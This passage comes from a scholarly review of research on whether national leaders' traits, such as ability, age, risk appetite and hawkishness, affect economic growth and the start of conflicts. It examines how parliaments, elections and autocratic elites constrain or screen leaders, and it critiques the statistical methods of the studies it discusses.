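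The finding is more credible because it also holds with a different measure, how often parliaments met in each century. Ottinger and Voigtländer find that the effect of ability disappears where parliament met in about half of all years. Around a quarter of reigns reached that level, so the result does not depend on a handful of kings. But a parliament that met often could not necessarily stop the king.

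### Educated leaders, heirs and assassins

Other economists have looked for traits that explain why one leader's departure matters more than another's. *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) extended the study of chance departures back to 1875 and added information on leaders' education. Berry and Fowler (2021) report in *Leadership or luck?* that the study found growth fell when a less educated leader replaced a more educated one, and rose when the opposite happened. Education is only a rough guide to ability. The choice of successor is also not random, even after a death in office, so a country that replaces an educated president with an uneducated general may also be changing in other ways.

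Besley and Reynal-Querol's *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (2017) reports that, since 1875, economies with weak constraints on the executive have grown faster under hereditary rulers than under other leaders. They suggest that rulers who expect their children to inherit the country take a longer view. This is a correlation, without the element of chance that makes the studies of leaders' deaths persuasive, but it suggests that constraints may limit the effect of a ruler's aims as well as ability.

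*Hit or Miss?*, a 2009 paper by the same two economists, examines the assassinations that their study of natural deaths had excluded. It compares successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Attempts do not happen at random, but once someone has fired a shot or thrown a bomb, luck largely determines whether the leader survives. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. The assassination of democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions.

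This result complicates treating institutions as a moderator of leaders' effects. If assassinating a leader can make a country more likely to become a democracy, then constraints had been weak partly because of that leader.

The assassination study also found effects on the intensity of small-scale conflicts, which the study of natural deaths had not. This is some evidence that chance events affecting leaders can alter the course of a war, but it is poor evidence about leaders' traits, because a murder can inflame a conflict whatever the victim was like. The study compares successful attempts with failed ones, and a failed attempt can have consequences too, for instance if the survivor uses it as a pretext for arresting opponents. Its estimates therefore don't measure the effect of an assassination compared with no attempt.

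### Noisy growth in autocracies

Easterly and Pennings accept that leaders affect growth but doubt that anyone can tell which leaders are good for it. They estimated a separate effect for each of 646 leaders who had served at least three years, and only 44 of the effects were statistically significant. Democratic leaders made up 27 percent of the sample but 16 of those 44. About 9 percent of democrats therefore had a significant effect, compared with 6 percent of autocrats, which seems to contradict the idea that autocrats matter more.

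The explanation is noise, meaning the year-to-year variation in growth that remains after allowing for the leader, the country and shocks to the region. Its standard deviation is 5.0 points in autocracies and countries in transition, but 2.6 in established democracies. The estimates of leader effects rely on a method that education researchers use to judge teachers from their pupils' erratic test scores. It attributes only part of the growth above or below normal to each leader, and that part is smaller when the country is noisier or the term is shorter.

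The table applies their formula to a leader who serves six years. It takes the country's normal growth rate as known to keep the arithmetic simple. The first two rows are their estimates, and the last two are calculated from those.

| | Autocracies and countries in transition | Established democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of leader effects | 1.35 points | 1.04 points |
| Standard deviation of annual noise | 5.0 points | 2.6 points |
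| Share of unusual growth credited to the leader | 30% | 49% |
| Unusual growth needed for a significant effect | 7.3 points a year | 3.0 points a year |

An autocrat would have to beat normal growth by more than 7 percentage points a year for six years before the method could confidently distinguish skill from luck, and very few do. Seretse Khama of Botswana passes the test, as does Lee Kuan Yew, helped by his thirty years in office. Deng Xiaoping does not, partly because Chinese growth data are so noisy and partly because China also grew quickly under most of its other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower is on the list of significantly bad leaders, in part because Europe grew so fast during his presidency.

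Some of the noise may come from false statistics. Easterly and Pennings cite research, based on satellite images of night-time lights, that suggests autocracies systematically overstate their growth. When Easterly and Pennings repeated their analysis with other sources of growth data, the list of leaders with statistically significant effects often changed.

This is a strong argument against praising or blaming individual dictators for growth, but a much weaker one against Jones and Olken, who asked whether leaders matter as a group. Autocrats' effects on growth can vary more than those of democratic leaders and still be harder to tell apart. Easterly and Pennings estimate the variation at 1.35 points for autocrats and 1.04 for democratic leaders, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

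Jones and Olken calculated J using estimates of ordinary fluctuations for whole regions rather than for each country. If autocracies are noisier than their democratic neighbours, J will therefore be too high for autocrats. But noise alone cannot explain the result, because the rank test, which compares each country only with itself, also showed unusual changes after autocrats died.

The main disagreement is about democracies, where Jones and Olken found no leader effect and Easterly and Pennings estimate a spread of about 1 point. The second estimate assumes that each year's noise is independent of the last. But booms and slumps usually persist for several years, so one that happens to fall within a leader's term will look like the leader's effect. Berry and Fowler estimate that the correlation between one year's growth and the next is about one-third in democracies. With noise of 2.6 points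 and six-year terms, a correlation of that size would create an apparent leader effect of about 1 point even if all leaders were identical.

That calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because Easterly and Pennings first remove shocks that hit a whole region. The same calculation for autocracies would also produce a false spread, of between 1.2 and 1.8 points. Only a test that allows for lasting booms and slumps in both kinds of regime could settle the matter.

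### Shuffling the order of leaders

Berry and Fowler designed such a test. Suppose a country had three leaders, who served for four, nine and two years. The researchers first measure how much of the variation in growth the actual terms account for. Then they shuffle the leaders but not the growth record, so the terms might last nine, two and four years. Long booms and slumps will fit the shuffled terms about as well as the real ones. But if leaders matter, growth should fit the real terms better, because it should shift when the leader actually changed.

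They applied the test to growth between 1876 and 2010, shuffling the leaders 1,000 times. The leaders' actual terms accounted for 27.5 percent of the variation in growth. The shuffled terms accounted for 24.4 percent on average, so a researcher could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of leaders. Still, only three of the 1,000 shuffles accounted for more of the variation than the actual terms did.

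| Countries | Number | Real terms | Shuffled terms | Shuffles that beat the real order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always autocratic | 29 | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Changed regime | 89 | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| Always democratic | 35 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |

In countries that were always democratic, leaders' actual terms fitted growth no better than shuffled ones. This supports Jones and Olken, and suggests that much of the spread Easterly and Pennings found among democratic leaders reflects economic cycles. Both of the other groups show evidence of leader effects. The evidence is clearest in countries that changed regime, but new leaders there often arrive with a new constitution, so the measured leader effect may include the effect of the constitution.

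The test is better at detecting leader effects than at measuring their size. Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries. They multiply this by the standard deviation of growth, 6.0 percentage points, and conclude that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points, very close to Jones and Olken's figure. But if 24 percent is a share of the variance, the calculation should use its square root, which gives about 2.9 points, and the match between the two studies may be a coincidence.

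The agreement on which countries show leader effects is more reassuring, because the two methods tend to err in opposite directions. A sudden death may disrupt the economy whoever takes over, and Jones and Olken's method could mistake that disruption for a difference between leaders. Berry and Fowler point out that in the 2011 study of educated leaders, annual growth fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points after unexpected departures, which looks like an effect of disruption. In Berry and Fowler's test, such disruption makes leader effects harder to find. Jones and Olken's result for autocrats also holds when they ignore the first two years after the death, and growth after autocrats died was, if anything, slightly higher than before.

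Democratic leaders may have influence even if they have no detectable effect on growth. Berry and Fowler ran the same test on American state governors, who face legislatures, courts and a federal government. Governors had no detectable effect on income or employment in their states, but they did affect how much revenue the state raised and how much property crime it suffered. Differences between Republicans and Democrats did not explain these effects. Constraints may prevent a leader from changing the whole economy but still allow considerable influence in particular areas of policy. Berry and Fowler note that screening could also explain why they found no effect on growth in democracies.

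### From ability to appetite for risk

None of these studies measured appetite for risk, which may affect results differently from ability. An abler leader should improve average growth or hold more territory at the end of a reign. A bolder leader may get the same results on average but with a wider spread. Easterly and Pennings's method, for example, treats a boom and a crash as noise even if a reckless dictator caused both within one term. Leaders may therefore cause some of the extra noise in autocracies. Researchers could test this by checking whether the volatility of growth, as well as its average rate, changes when an autocrat dies.

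The study of monarchs is more relevant to risk-taking because it includes wars. Ottinger and Voigtländer find that abler rulers fought fewer foreign wars but won a larger share of their battles, which suggests that they were better at choosing when to fight. A king who enters a hopeless war may simply be bad at judging the odds, rather than drawn to danger. Good advisers could help him see the odds more accurately, but that would not help a king who already understood them and liked them.

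Ottinger and Voigtländer report in their supplement that inbreeding also lowered emotional stability and similar traits of temperament, almost as much as it lowered intellect. In an exploratory analysis, they attribute about three-quarters of inbreeding's effect on state performance to intellect and a much smaller part to temperament. Rashness or timidity may therefore have contributed to the territorial losses of inbred kings, but the data cannot show how much. The test of constraints does not help here because its outcomes were territory and urban population, not the decision to go to war.

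Jones and Olken's failure to find an effect on conflict should count for little as evidence against leader effects. In the model from the first section, an unconstrained leader starts a gamble in 10 percent of years on average, and one standard deviation of risk appetite adds 8 percentage points. A test like theirs, with 29 leader deaths and five years on either side of each, would detect even this very large effect only about one time in three. Real wars are rarer than the model's gambles, so the chance of detecting an effect on them would be lower.

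Institutions that neutralise a leader's incompetence may not neutralise boldness equally well. Ministers can make up for a dull king by doing the work themselves, often with his consent, but to restrain a bold one they have to oppose something he wants. A country's growth over five years also depends on thousands of decisions, so parliaments and officials have many chances to correct a leader's mistakes, whereas they may have only one chance to correct an order to attack.

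## Leader backgrounds and the start of conflicts under different regimes

Researchers who study armed conflict mostly look for signs of boldness in leaders' lives before they took office. Their main source is the Leader Experience, Attribute, and Decision (LEAD) dataset, which Ellis, Horowitz and Stam (2015) describe in *Introducing the LEAD Dataset*. It covers more than 2,000 national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and records their childhood, education, family life, occupations and military experience before they took power.

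Most of these studies use the start of a militarized dispute as their outcome, meaning that one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Disputes are much more common than wars, which makes statistical analysis easier, but many are minor. A navy can start one by seizing a foreign fishing boat, perhaps without the head of government knowing. Such incidents weaken the measured link between a leader's character and the start of disputes, even if character matters a great deal for the few decisions that could ruin a country.

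### A risk score from life histories

*Why Leaders Fight*, by the creators of LEAD, turns these life histories into a risk score for each leader. *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz 2016) singles out two experiences that made leaders more willing to take risks. One is taking part in a rebellion. Most rebellions fail, so joining one is risky, and a rebel who ends up in power has learned that taking risks can succeed. The other is serving in the military without seeing combat. Such leaders are familiar with force but have never risked death in battle. Kaiser Wilhelm II fits this pattern, but Jimmy Carter, who served on submarines and never fought, is an exception.

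Ellis and colleagues report that a leader's risk score affected the chance of war much more in autocracies than in democracies. They attribute this to the weaker constraints on autocrats, such as Stalin and Mao. The restraint argument predicts this result, but the evidence is less convincing because the score reflects how often leaders with similar backgrounds started disputes, so it is partly based on the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

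This could also create a false difference between regimes. If autocrats started most of the disputes, the score will mainly capture what distinguishes belligerent autocrats from peaceful ones. It will then predict democratic leaders' behaviour less well, even if their characters matter just as much.

### Soldiers and rebels

*How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2014) uses data on more than 2,500 heads of state to test the effects of military and rebel experience separately. The leaders most likely to start disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat. These two backgrounds predicted conflict under a fairly wide range of institutions, while combat experience did so mainly in severe autocracies or where civilians had little control over the military.

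Leaders' combat experience matters most where institutions are weakest, which is consistent with stronger institutions restraining leaders. But the dataset can group very different people together as combat veterans. One who runs a severe autocracy is often a career officer who took power with the army's help, while one who runs a democracy may be a lawyer who was once a conscript. The officer's government may start more disputes because the army has more influence over it, regardless of how combat affected the officer's attitude to risk.

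The result for rebels is harder to reconcile with restraint, because restraint should weaken the effect of any trait that makes leaders belligerent. But few former rebels have governed democracies, since rebellion is mostly a route to power in autocracies. Menachem Begin in Israel and Nelson Mandela in South Africa are among the exceptions. With so few cases, the estimate for former rebels under institutional constraints depends heavily on the circumstances of a few countries, and Israel would probably have had many disputes under any prime minister.

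### Age and the reversal in personalist regimes

The results for age fit least well with the idea that institutional constraints simply weaken the effect of leaders' traits. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) examined more than 100,000 observations of pairs of countries between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start disputes and to escalate them. This link was strongest in intermediate regimes, which fall between autocracy and democracy, and weaker in democracies. In personalist regimes, however, the relative risk of conflict fell as leaders grew older.

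The effect of age is negative in personalist regimes and peaks at intermediate levels of constraint. If age worked like appetite for risk in the model from the first section, its effect would be most strongly positive in personalist regimes, because constraint in that model weakens a trait's effect but never makes it negative.

One possible reason is that an older leader's position can differ between regimes. A personalist ruler may seize power young and grow old in office, so the oldest rulers are also the most secure, whereas a 70-year-old democratic leader may have taken office only last year. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, offer a formal model in which time in office, rather than age, affects the decision to start a dispute. Supporters of a long-serving leader expect more private rewards and become more loyal, especially where the leader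 depends on a small group. Democratic leaders generally avoid disputes, but may "gamble for resurrection" when they risk losing power, hoping that a success abroad will save them. Because leaders age as they serve, it is easy to mistake an effect of time in office for an effect of age.

Countries may also choose older leaders when they expect trouble. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) addressed this by studying very close democratic elections between candidates of very different ages. When a few votes decide the result, the winner's age is close to random and should have little to do with the dangers the country faces. The study found the opposite of the general pattern from 2005. Countries where the older candidate narrowly won were much less likely to engage in military conflict than those where the younger candidate narrowly won.

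Both findings could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of all years are calm and half are dangerous, and that older leaders are always 2 percentage points less likely than younger ones to start a dispute. In a personalist regime, a leader's age is unrelated to whether a year is dangerous. In a democracy, voters put an older leader in office in 30 percent of calm years and 70 percent of dangerous ones.

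| Leader | Calm year | Dangerous year | Average in the personalist regime | Average in the democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 4% | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| Older | 2% | 12% | 7% | 9% |

One explanation is that age has the same calming effect in democracies and personalist regimes, and that institutions changed who took office in dangerous years but not how any leader behaved. A researcher who looked only at the averages would then find older leaders more belligerent in democracies and less belligerent in personalist regimes, as the 2005 study reported. This explanation is speculative, and it does not account for the intermediate regimes, where voters usually have less say than in democracies but the link with age was strongest.

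Bertoli and colleagues also compared democracies with one another and found that, in presidential systems, the winner's age had a much larger effect when the president's party controlled the legislature. This supports the idea that institutions restrain leaders, because such a legislature is a weaker check. But age also had a much larger effect in more consolidated democracies, which usually score higher on indices of constraint. Bertoli and colleagues suggest that leaders there are more secure in office and so freer to follow their own inclinations.

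Even in close elections, older candidates may differ from younger ones in experience or party, so the study measures the effect of electing the older candidate, including whatever else usually comes with age. Dividing the elections by type of government also leaves fewer cases in each group. Still, close elections provide better evidence on age than the comparison of all leaders, because they remove the most obvious source of bias.

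### A direct measure of hawkishness

Age and military service are indirect signs of what a leader thinks about using force. *A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force* (Carter and Smith, 2020) combines many such signs, drawn from background experiences, political orientation and psychological traits, into one score for every national leader between 1875 and 2004. Carter and Smith wanted a measure that covered more leaders than existing measures did and depended less on the conflicts those leaders had taken part in.

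Carter and Smith estimated leaders' willingness to use force with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner infers a pupil's ability from a set of answers, giving more weight to the questions that best separate strong pupils from weak ones. Carter and Smith used facts about each leader in place of answers. The method needs a starting point, so they initially placed Hitler at +1, the Dalai Lama at −1 and everyone else at 0. The data then moved each leader's score up or down. Every score has its own margin of error.

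In the textbook chapter *Leaders and War* (2026), Miles Williams checks whether the scores look sensible. Many leaders cluster around −0.5, and about 42 percent are above zero. Hitler, Mussolini, Franco and Tojo are all well above it. Georgios Kondylis, a Greek general who took power in a coup, has the highest score, nearly +2. It is odder that Franklin Roosevelt is slightly more dovish than Neville Chamberlain, and that Jimmy Carter is on the hawkish side. Bill Clinton has the lowest score, −0.74, although he ordered the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. The scores may be useful for averages over hundreds of leaders, but they are unreliable for individual leaders.

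The measure also depends partly on conflict data. Where the meaning of a background experience was unclear, Carter and Smith coded it by whether it was positively or negatively correlated with starting disputes. This is a milder problem than the one with the risk score, because the disputes decided only the direction in which some experiences counted, not how much.

Williams then tested whether the scores predict conflict. Each observation is one leader in one year, and the model accounts for the number of neighbouring countries, great-power status and the time since the country last started a conflict. The estimated chance of starting at least one conflict in a year rose from about 3 percent for the most dovish leader to 6 percent for the most hawkish. Doubling the risk is a substantial effect, but very few pairs of leaders differ that much. Increasing a leader's score from −0.5 to +0.5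 raises the estimated chance from about 3.2 percent to 4.1 percent.

### Does democracy flatten the effect?

Williams tested this directly in another teaching chapter, *Unchecked Interests*. The model predicts whether a leader starts a militarized dispute in a given year, based on the leader's willingness to use force, the country's level of democracy and the interaction between the two. Williams ran it with three measures of democracy.

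| Measure of democracy | Levels compared | Is the effect of hawkishness weaker in democracies? |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | −6 and +6 | Yes, but still positive |
| Unified Democracy Scores | −1.5 and +1.5 | Yes |
| V-Dem electoral democracy | 0.2 and 0.8 | No |

Williams suggests that V-Dem's electoral index produces a different result because it emphasises elections and free media, while Polity includes constraints on the executive. That would fit Williams's later result in *American Backsliding?*, where legislative oversight mattered more than democracy in general. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the Unified Democracy Scores combine many other indices, including Polity, so the first two rows of the table are not independent. Both analyses also come from the same researcher and use the same measure of hawkishness. *Unchecked Interests* does not adjust for borders or great-power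 status, and Williams describes it as a demonstration that only begins to explore the subject.

In all studies of this kind, leaders' traits can appear to matter less in some countries even when the model contains no interaction. Williams's models, like most in this field, use a logistic curve, which works with the odds of a dispute. Suppose going from the most dovish leader to the most hawkish roughly doubles those odds in every country. Where a dove starts disputes in 3 percent of years, a hawk does so in about 6 percent. Where institutions or geography keep the dove's rate at 1 percent, the hawk's rate is about 2 percent. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1, and the line on a graph is much flatter.

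In *Unchecked Interests*, Williams judges the interaction between leaders' hawkishness and institutions from graphs of predicted probabilities. If democracies start fewer disputes whoever leads them, their line would be somewhat flatter even if institutions did not restrain hawks more than doves. The flatter line would still mean that electing a hawk adds less risk. A convincing test would report the change in risk in both percentage points and odds, with a margin of error for each.

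### Hawks who take office because a crisis is coming

Even when a trait is measured before a leader takes office, the country may have chosen that leader for reasons related to the danger of war. Jeff Carter, in *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, summarises a study of leaders between 1919 and 2001 that allowed the start of international crises and the removal of leaders to affect each other. Carter first estimated how likely a country was to start a crisis, using factors such as its military strength and whether it had a rival or a territorial dispute.

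When these circumstances made a crisis likely, doves were more likely than hawks to lose power. When a crisis was unlikely, they were not. New leaders also tended to be more hawkish than their predecessors when a crisis was likely. This may be because the threat of conflict makes people prefer dominant leaders. *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders* (Laustsen et al., 2025) reviews experiments in which reminders of terrorism or war had this effect.

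A simple comparison of hawks and doves will exaggerate the effect of hawkishness, because danger both brings hawks to power and leads to conflict. Adjusting for a country's rivals and borders removes some of this bias, but voters and party leaders may react to threats that no dataset records, such as a neighbour's secret mobilisation.

The bias could affect the comparison between regimes in either direction. Democracies can replace a dovish leader at the next election, while a dictator's supporters may have no safe way to remove him. Selection would then inflate the apparent effect of hawkishness more in democracies, where the true effect would be even weaker than it looks. But where an army can easily depose a civilian dictator it considers soft, selection could inflate the effect more in autocracies, and democracies would seem to restrain their leaders more than they do.

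Carter also found that the difference between hawks and doves narrowed as leaders' risk of removal rose. The reasoning is that a hawk who is secure in office is free to start a conflict, whereas a dove has no wish to start one, however secure. This agrees with the finding that age mattered more in consolidated democracies, and suggests that the threat of removal limits the effect of leaders' traits. But Polity does not count the threat of a coup as a constraint, so a study that uses it may class some of the leaders most at risk of removal as unconstrained.

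The threat of removal does not always discourage conflict. If the people who can remove a leader want a hawk when a crisis is near, the leaders most likely to fight face the weakest threat. Carter concludes that domestic audiences restrain leaders less consistently than many theories suggest.

### Screening that looks like restraint

Even when no crisis is looming, the effect of screening who becomes leader can be mistaken for the effect of restraining leaders in office. Measuring the leaders' trait should separate the two, but measurement error can make the estimated relationship between the trait and starting conflicts look weaker even when institutions only screen leaders.

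Suppose leaders are unrestrained under every regime, and each one-unit increase in a leader's risk appetite raises the chance of a gamble by 8 percentage points. Researchers measure the trait with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. In an autocracy that doesn't screen its leaders, the true trait has a standard deviation of 1, so it accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 percent, of the variance in the measured scores. The estimated slope shrinks by the same proportion, to 6.4 points. In a democracy where parties screen out extreme candidates, the true standard deviation is 0.5, so the trait accounts for only half of the variance in the scores and the estimated slope is 4 points. A researcher would conclude that democratic institutions had weakened the trait's effect by more than a third, even though they did not restrain leaders in office. Carter and Smith publish the margin of error for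 each score, but Williams's two teaching analyses use only the average estimates.

Screening can also produce leaders who share a background but differ in temperament. A former rebel who wins a party's nomination and then a national election has persuaded many cautious people, and is probably more moderate than one who took power by force. LEAD may record the same experience for both. If the elected rebel starts fewer wars, the cause may be his moderation rather than the parliament he faces.

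The comparison of presidents with and without a legislative majority suffers less from these problems. All of them were elected, so screening should differ less among them than between democracies and dictatorships. But party control of the legislature is not random. Voters who give a president's party a majority may also share the president's views on force, in which case public support could also explain why the president is freer to act.

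A study of legislators also supports the view that institutions restrain leaders. Kikuta (2023) examined close races between men and women, using data on 270,553 candidates in 253 legislative elections across 50 countries. Narrow victories by women reduced the state's military actions abroad, but only where the legislature had to approve such actions. Legislators' personal characteristics apparently affected policy through their votes, as they should under a working check. The finding also implies that when a legislature has this power, decisions on war still depend on personal characteristics, but those of several hundred more people, among whom extremes are likely to cancel out.

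### How much the data can detect

Relatively few published studies directly test whether institutions change the effect of leaders' traits on conflict, and recent work has not filled the gap. *Leader Similarity and International Sanctions* (2026) calls statistical evidence that leaders matter in international politics "comparatively scarce". DiLorenzo and Rooney (2025), in *Leader similarity and international conflict*, study how alike two countries' leaders are, not whether institutions restrain them. Miller (2026), in *Looks that kill*, uses the ratio of a leader's facial width to height as a sign of aggression because it is available for most leaders since the Second World War. Using this measure would increase the number of cases, but researchers dispute whether face shape reveals much about aggression.

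Researchers have very few conflicts to study. With about 100 independent countries in an average year, the period from 1875 to 2004 contains roughly 13,000 leader-years. If leaders start conflicts in 4 percent of them, there are only about 500 conflicts. Studying pairs of countries produces much larger samples but adds few leaders. One person who governs for 20 years in a world with 150 other states appears in 3,000 observations, one for each pair in each year, all with the same life history.

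A rough calculation shows how much data a study would need to detect an effect of constraint on the gap between hawks and doves. It assumes equal numbers of hawks at +0.5 and doves at −0.5 on Carter and Smith's scale, with half of all leader-years constrained. On Williams's curve, the average gap between the two groups is about 1 percentage point. If constraint removed the gap completely, the gap among unconstrained leaders would have to be about 2 points, and a study would need roughly 12,000 leader-years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between constrained and unconstrained leaders. If constraint only halved the gap, from about 1.3 points to 0.7, the study would need roughly 100,000 leader-years.

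These figures are optimistic because they treat each year under the same leader as independent evidence. The available data might be just enough to detect a constraint that eliminates the effect of hawkishness, but they would usually miss one that halves it. A failure to find an interaction, as with V-Dem's electoral index, is therefore weak evidence that institutions make no difference. Studies that do find an interaction probably overestimate its size, because in samples this small only unusually large estimates are statistically significant.

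## Which autocracies restrain their leaders

Most comparisons of democracies with autocracies put the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's Iraq in the same category, although the two regimes differed in how much they restrained their leaders. Senior members of the Soviet Communist Party forced Nikita Khrushchev to retire in October 1964, whereas Saddam ruled Iraq for another twelve years after losing a war over Kuwait in 1991.

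Averaging over such different regimes hides the effect of constraints. Suppose that, in the model from the first section, half of all autocracies have a constraint score of 0.8 and the rest score 0. A one-standard-deviation increase in a leader's risk appetite then raises the probability of a gamble by 3.2 percentage points in the first group and by 8 points in the second. A researcher who treats autocracy as a single category will report an effect of about 5.6 points, which is too high for the constrained autocracies and too low for the others.

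### Weeks's four types

The political scientist Jessica Weeks proposed a finer division of autocracies in a 2012 article, *Strongmen and Straw Men*, and developed it in the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). Weeks classifies regimes by whether insiders can punish the leader and whether those insiders are mainly civilians or military officers.

Leaders who can lose their jobs over a failed war have a reason to avoid wars they may lose. Personalist rulers have less reason for caution because they can lose a war and stay in power.

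The threat of removal by insiders makes a leader cautious only if those insiders dislike risky wars. Weeks argues that civilian elites do. They rarely fight in person, but they suffer when a war damages the economy. In Weeks's view, they gain no more from fighting than democratic voters do and fear defeat just as much.

Officers also fear defeat, but Weeks expects them to be more willing to use force. Their training leads them to see force as a routine option, distrust diplomacy and worry about what will happen if they wait. They may also benefit from an arms build-up.

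The last premise is that people who gather all power into their own hands tend to be unusually ambitious and violent, whether or not they were soldiers. This premise concerns screening, or who gets into power, while the earlier ones concern restraint. If personalist regimes start more conflicts, the cause could therefore be the lack of punishment, the kind of person who ends up in charge, or both.

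| | Insiders can punish the leader | Insiders cannot punish the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine (the Soviet Union under Khrushchev) | Boss (Iraq under Saddam Hussein) |
| Military | Junta (Argentina in 1982) | Strongman (Uganda under Idi Amin) |

For machines and juntas, "civilian" and "military" describe the insiders. For bosses and strongmen, they describe the ruler's own background.

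Weeks tested the argument on data from 1946 to 1999. Each observation is an ordered pair of states in one year, and the outcome is whether the first state started a militarized dispute with the second. Using pairs let Weeks adjust for distance and shared interests, which strongly affect who fights whom. Bosses, strongmen and juntas all started disputes significantly more often than democracies did, but machines did not. Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) discuss these results with Weeks in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*.

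The book also reports that bosses and strongmen were more likely than other leaders to lose the wars they entered, and more likely to remain in office afterwards. This supports the first premise more directly than a count of disputes does, because it shows that personalist rulers tended to escape punishment for failure.

The results for juntas are less secure. Alex Weisiger, a reviewer in the roundtable, notes that juntas lost three of their eight wars, and that Japan fought four of the eight. Weeks counts only the Pacific War as a Japanese defeat. If Japan's war with China and its 1939 border war with the Soviet Union also count as defeats, juntas lost five of the eight.

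The four types also leave out many regimes. Weisiger counts 2,053 country-years of machines, juntas, bosses and strongmen, compared with 1,475 of new or unstable regimes and 1,446 of other stable autocracies, mostly monarchies. Post-revolutionary Iran is in the last group, although it could plausibly count as a machine because its senior clerics can hold leaders to account. Adding such cases might change the finding that machines are as peaceful as democracies.

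Weeks's test compares how often, on average, different regimes start disputes. It does not measure leaders' appetite for risk, so it cannot show whether that appetite matters more in some regimes than in others.

### Revolutionaries who become dictators

Researchers can use revolutions to study the leader and the regime separately. Earlier research found that revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, show that they also often lead to personalist rule. A revolutionary state might therefore be dangerous because its leader is aggressive or because nobody can restrain that leader.

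Colgan and Weeks compared the aftermaths of different revolutions. If revolutions generally bring risk-tolerant leaders to power, differences in what happens next are more likely to come from the new regime. They found that revolutions that produced personalist dictatorships were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that produced other kinds of government.

This is what one would expect if institutions restrain leaders, and it explains why some revolutions lead to war and others do not. But leaders partly shape the type of regime they lead. The boldest revolutionaries may be the ones who push their comrades aside, in which case personalist regimes would have had more aggressive leaders from the start. Comparing only regimes that follow revolutions reduces the differences between leaders but does not remove them.

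### Dangerous neighbourhoods

Military regimes may also start more disputes because of where they are. A country whose neighbour claims part of its land needs a large army, and a large army is well placed to seize power. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, found that collective military rule was two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in countries with no rivals.

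Kim then repeated the comparison of regimes for the years 1946 to 2000, using newer data on regime types. The table converts Kim's estimates into the odds of starting a dispute, relative to a democracy. The estimates in the last column allow each pair of states to have its own baseline rate of disputes, so a regime does not appear more prone to disputes merely because it has an old enemy.

| Regime | No adjustment for rivals | Adjusted for territorial rivals | Also adjusted for differences between pairs |
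|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The first column roughly matches Weeks's ranking, except that bosses have much higher odds than strongmen. The gap between juntas and machines is no longer statistically significant once Kim adjusts for territorial rivals. In the last column, machines have higher odds than juntas, though that difference could be due to chance, and strongmen are no more belligerent than machines. Military regimes started more territorial disputes than machines did, but not more disputes over other matters, which also suggests that their neighbourhoods are the cause.

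Bosses remain the most belligerent type throughout. Kim takes this as support for Weeks's emphasis on constraint, but the support is only partial, because strongmen should also stand out if the absence of punishment were the main cause of belligerence.

In the last two columns, machines start significantly more disputes than democracies, which also weakens Weeks's best-known finding. This may be partly because Kim's category of machines includes party regimes with a strong personalist element. When Kim counts disputes by country instead of by pair, machines are again indistinguishable from democracies.

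Adjusting for rivals can also remove part of the effect that Kim wants to estimate. One of Kim's two measures defines rivals as states that have had at least three disputes over the same issues, and a military government may have provoked those disputes. Kim acknowledges that military rulers may start rivalries to strengthen their own position.

### When insiders want war

Insiders who can punish a leader for fighting can also punish one for refusing to fight. Alexander Downes argues in the roundtable that Weeks's machines are peaceful only if civilians control the army. Japan's 1889 constitution let the army or navy bring down a government by withdrawing its minister. In 1931, Japanese troops in Manchuria defied the prime minister's orders by starting a war, and the cabinet could not stop their advance.

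Weeks replies that a regime's type depends on who holds the power to punish, so Japan counts as a junta by 1937 even though a civilian was prime minister. That is consistent, but it means that classifying a regime requires judging who really had power at the time, which can be hard. For example, Weeks classifies Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president in 1967, as a strongman whom nobody could punish. Downes, drawing on work by Risa Brooks, describes him as in a struggle with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, who sent troops into the Sinai without consulting Nasser. Kim's rules would classify the same regime as a junta.

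Hein Goemans makes a similar objection about Argentina. The navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, had backed General Leopoldo Galtieri's rise to the presidency on condition that the new government act on the Falklands. On this account, Galtieri invaded in 1982 partly because a colleague could remove him. Weeks agrees that Anaya's wishes mattered, but thinks the officers expected the invasion to succeed and were not gambling out of desperation.

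In both countries, constraint by elites increased the risk of war. It may still have reduced the influence of the leader's temperament, because a cautious general in Galtieri's place would have faced the same demand.

### Hawks in party regimes

In another teaching chapter, *Checks and Balances*, Williams combined Weeks's regime types with Carter and Smith's scores for leaders' hawkishness, or willingness to use force. The data cover leaders from 1945 to 1999. The model estimates the effect of hawkishness separately for each type of regime.

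The raw rates of dispute initiation were much as Weeks would expect, with bosses and strongmen highest, democracies among the lowest, and juntas and machines in between. The effects of hawkishness did not match her expectations. A more hawkish leader made a dispute considerably more likely under bosses and in machines, but the leader's score made little or no difference in democracies, juntas and strongman regimes.

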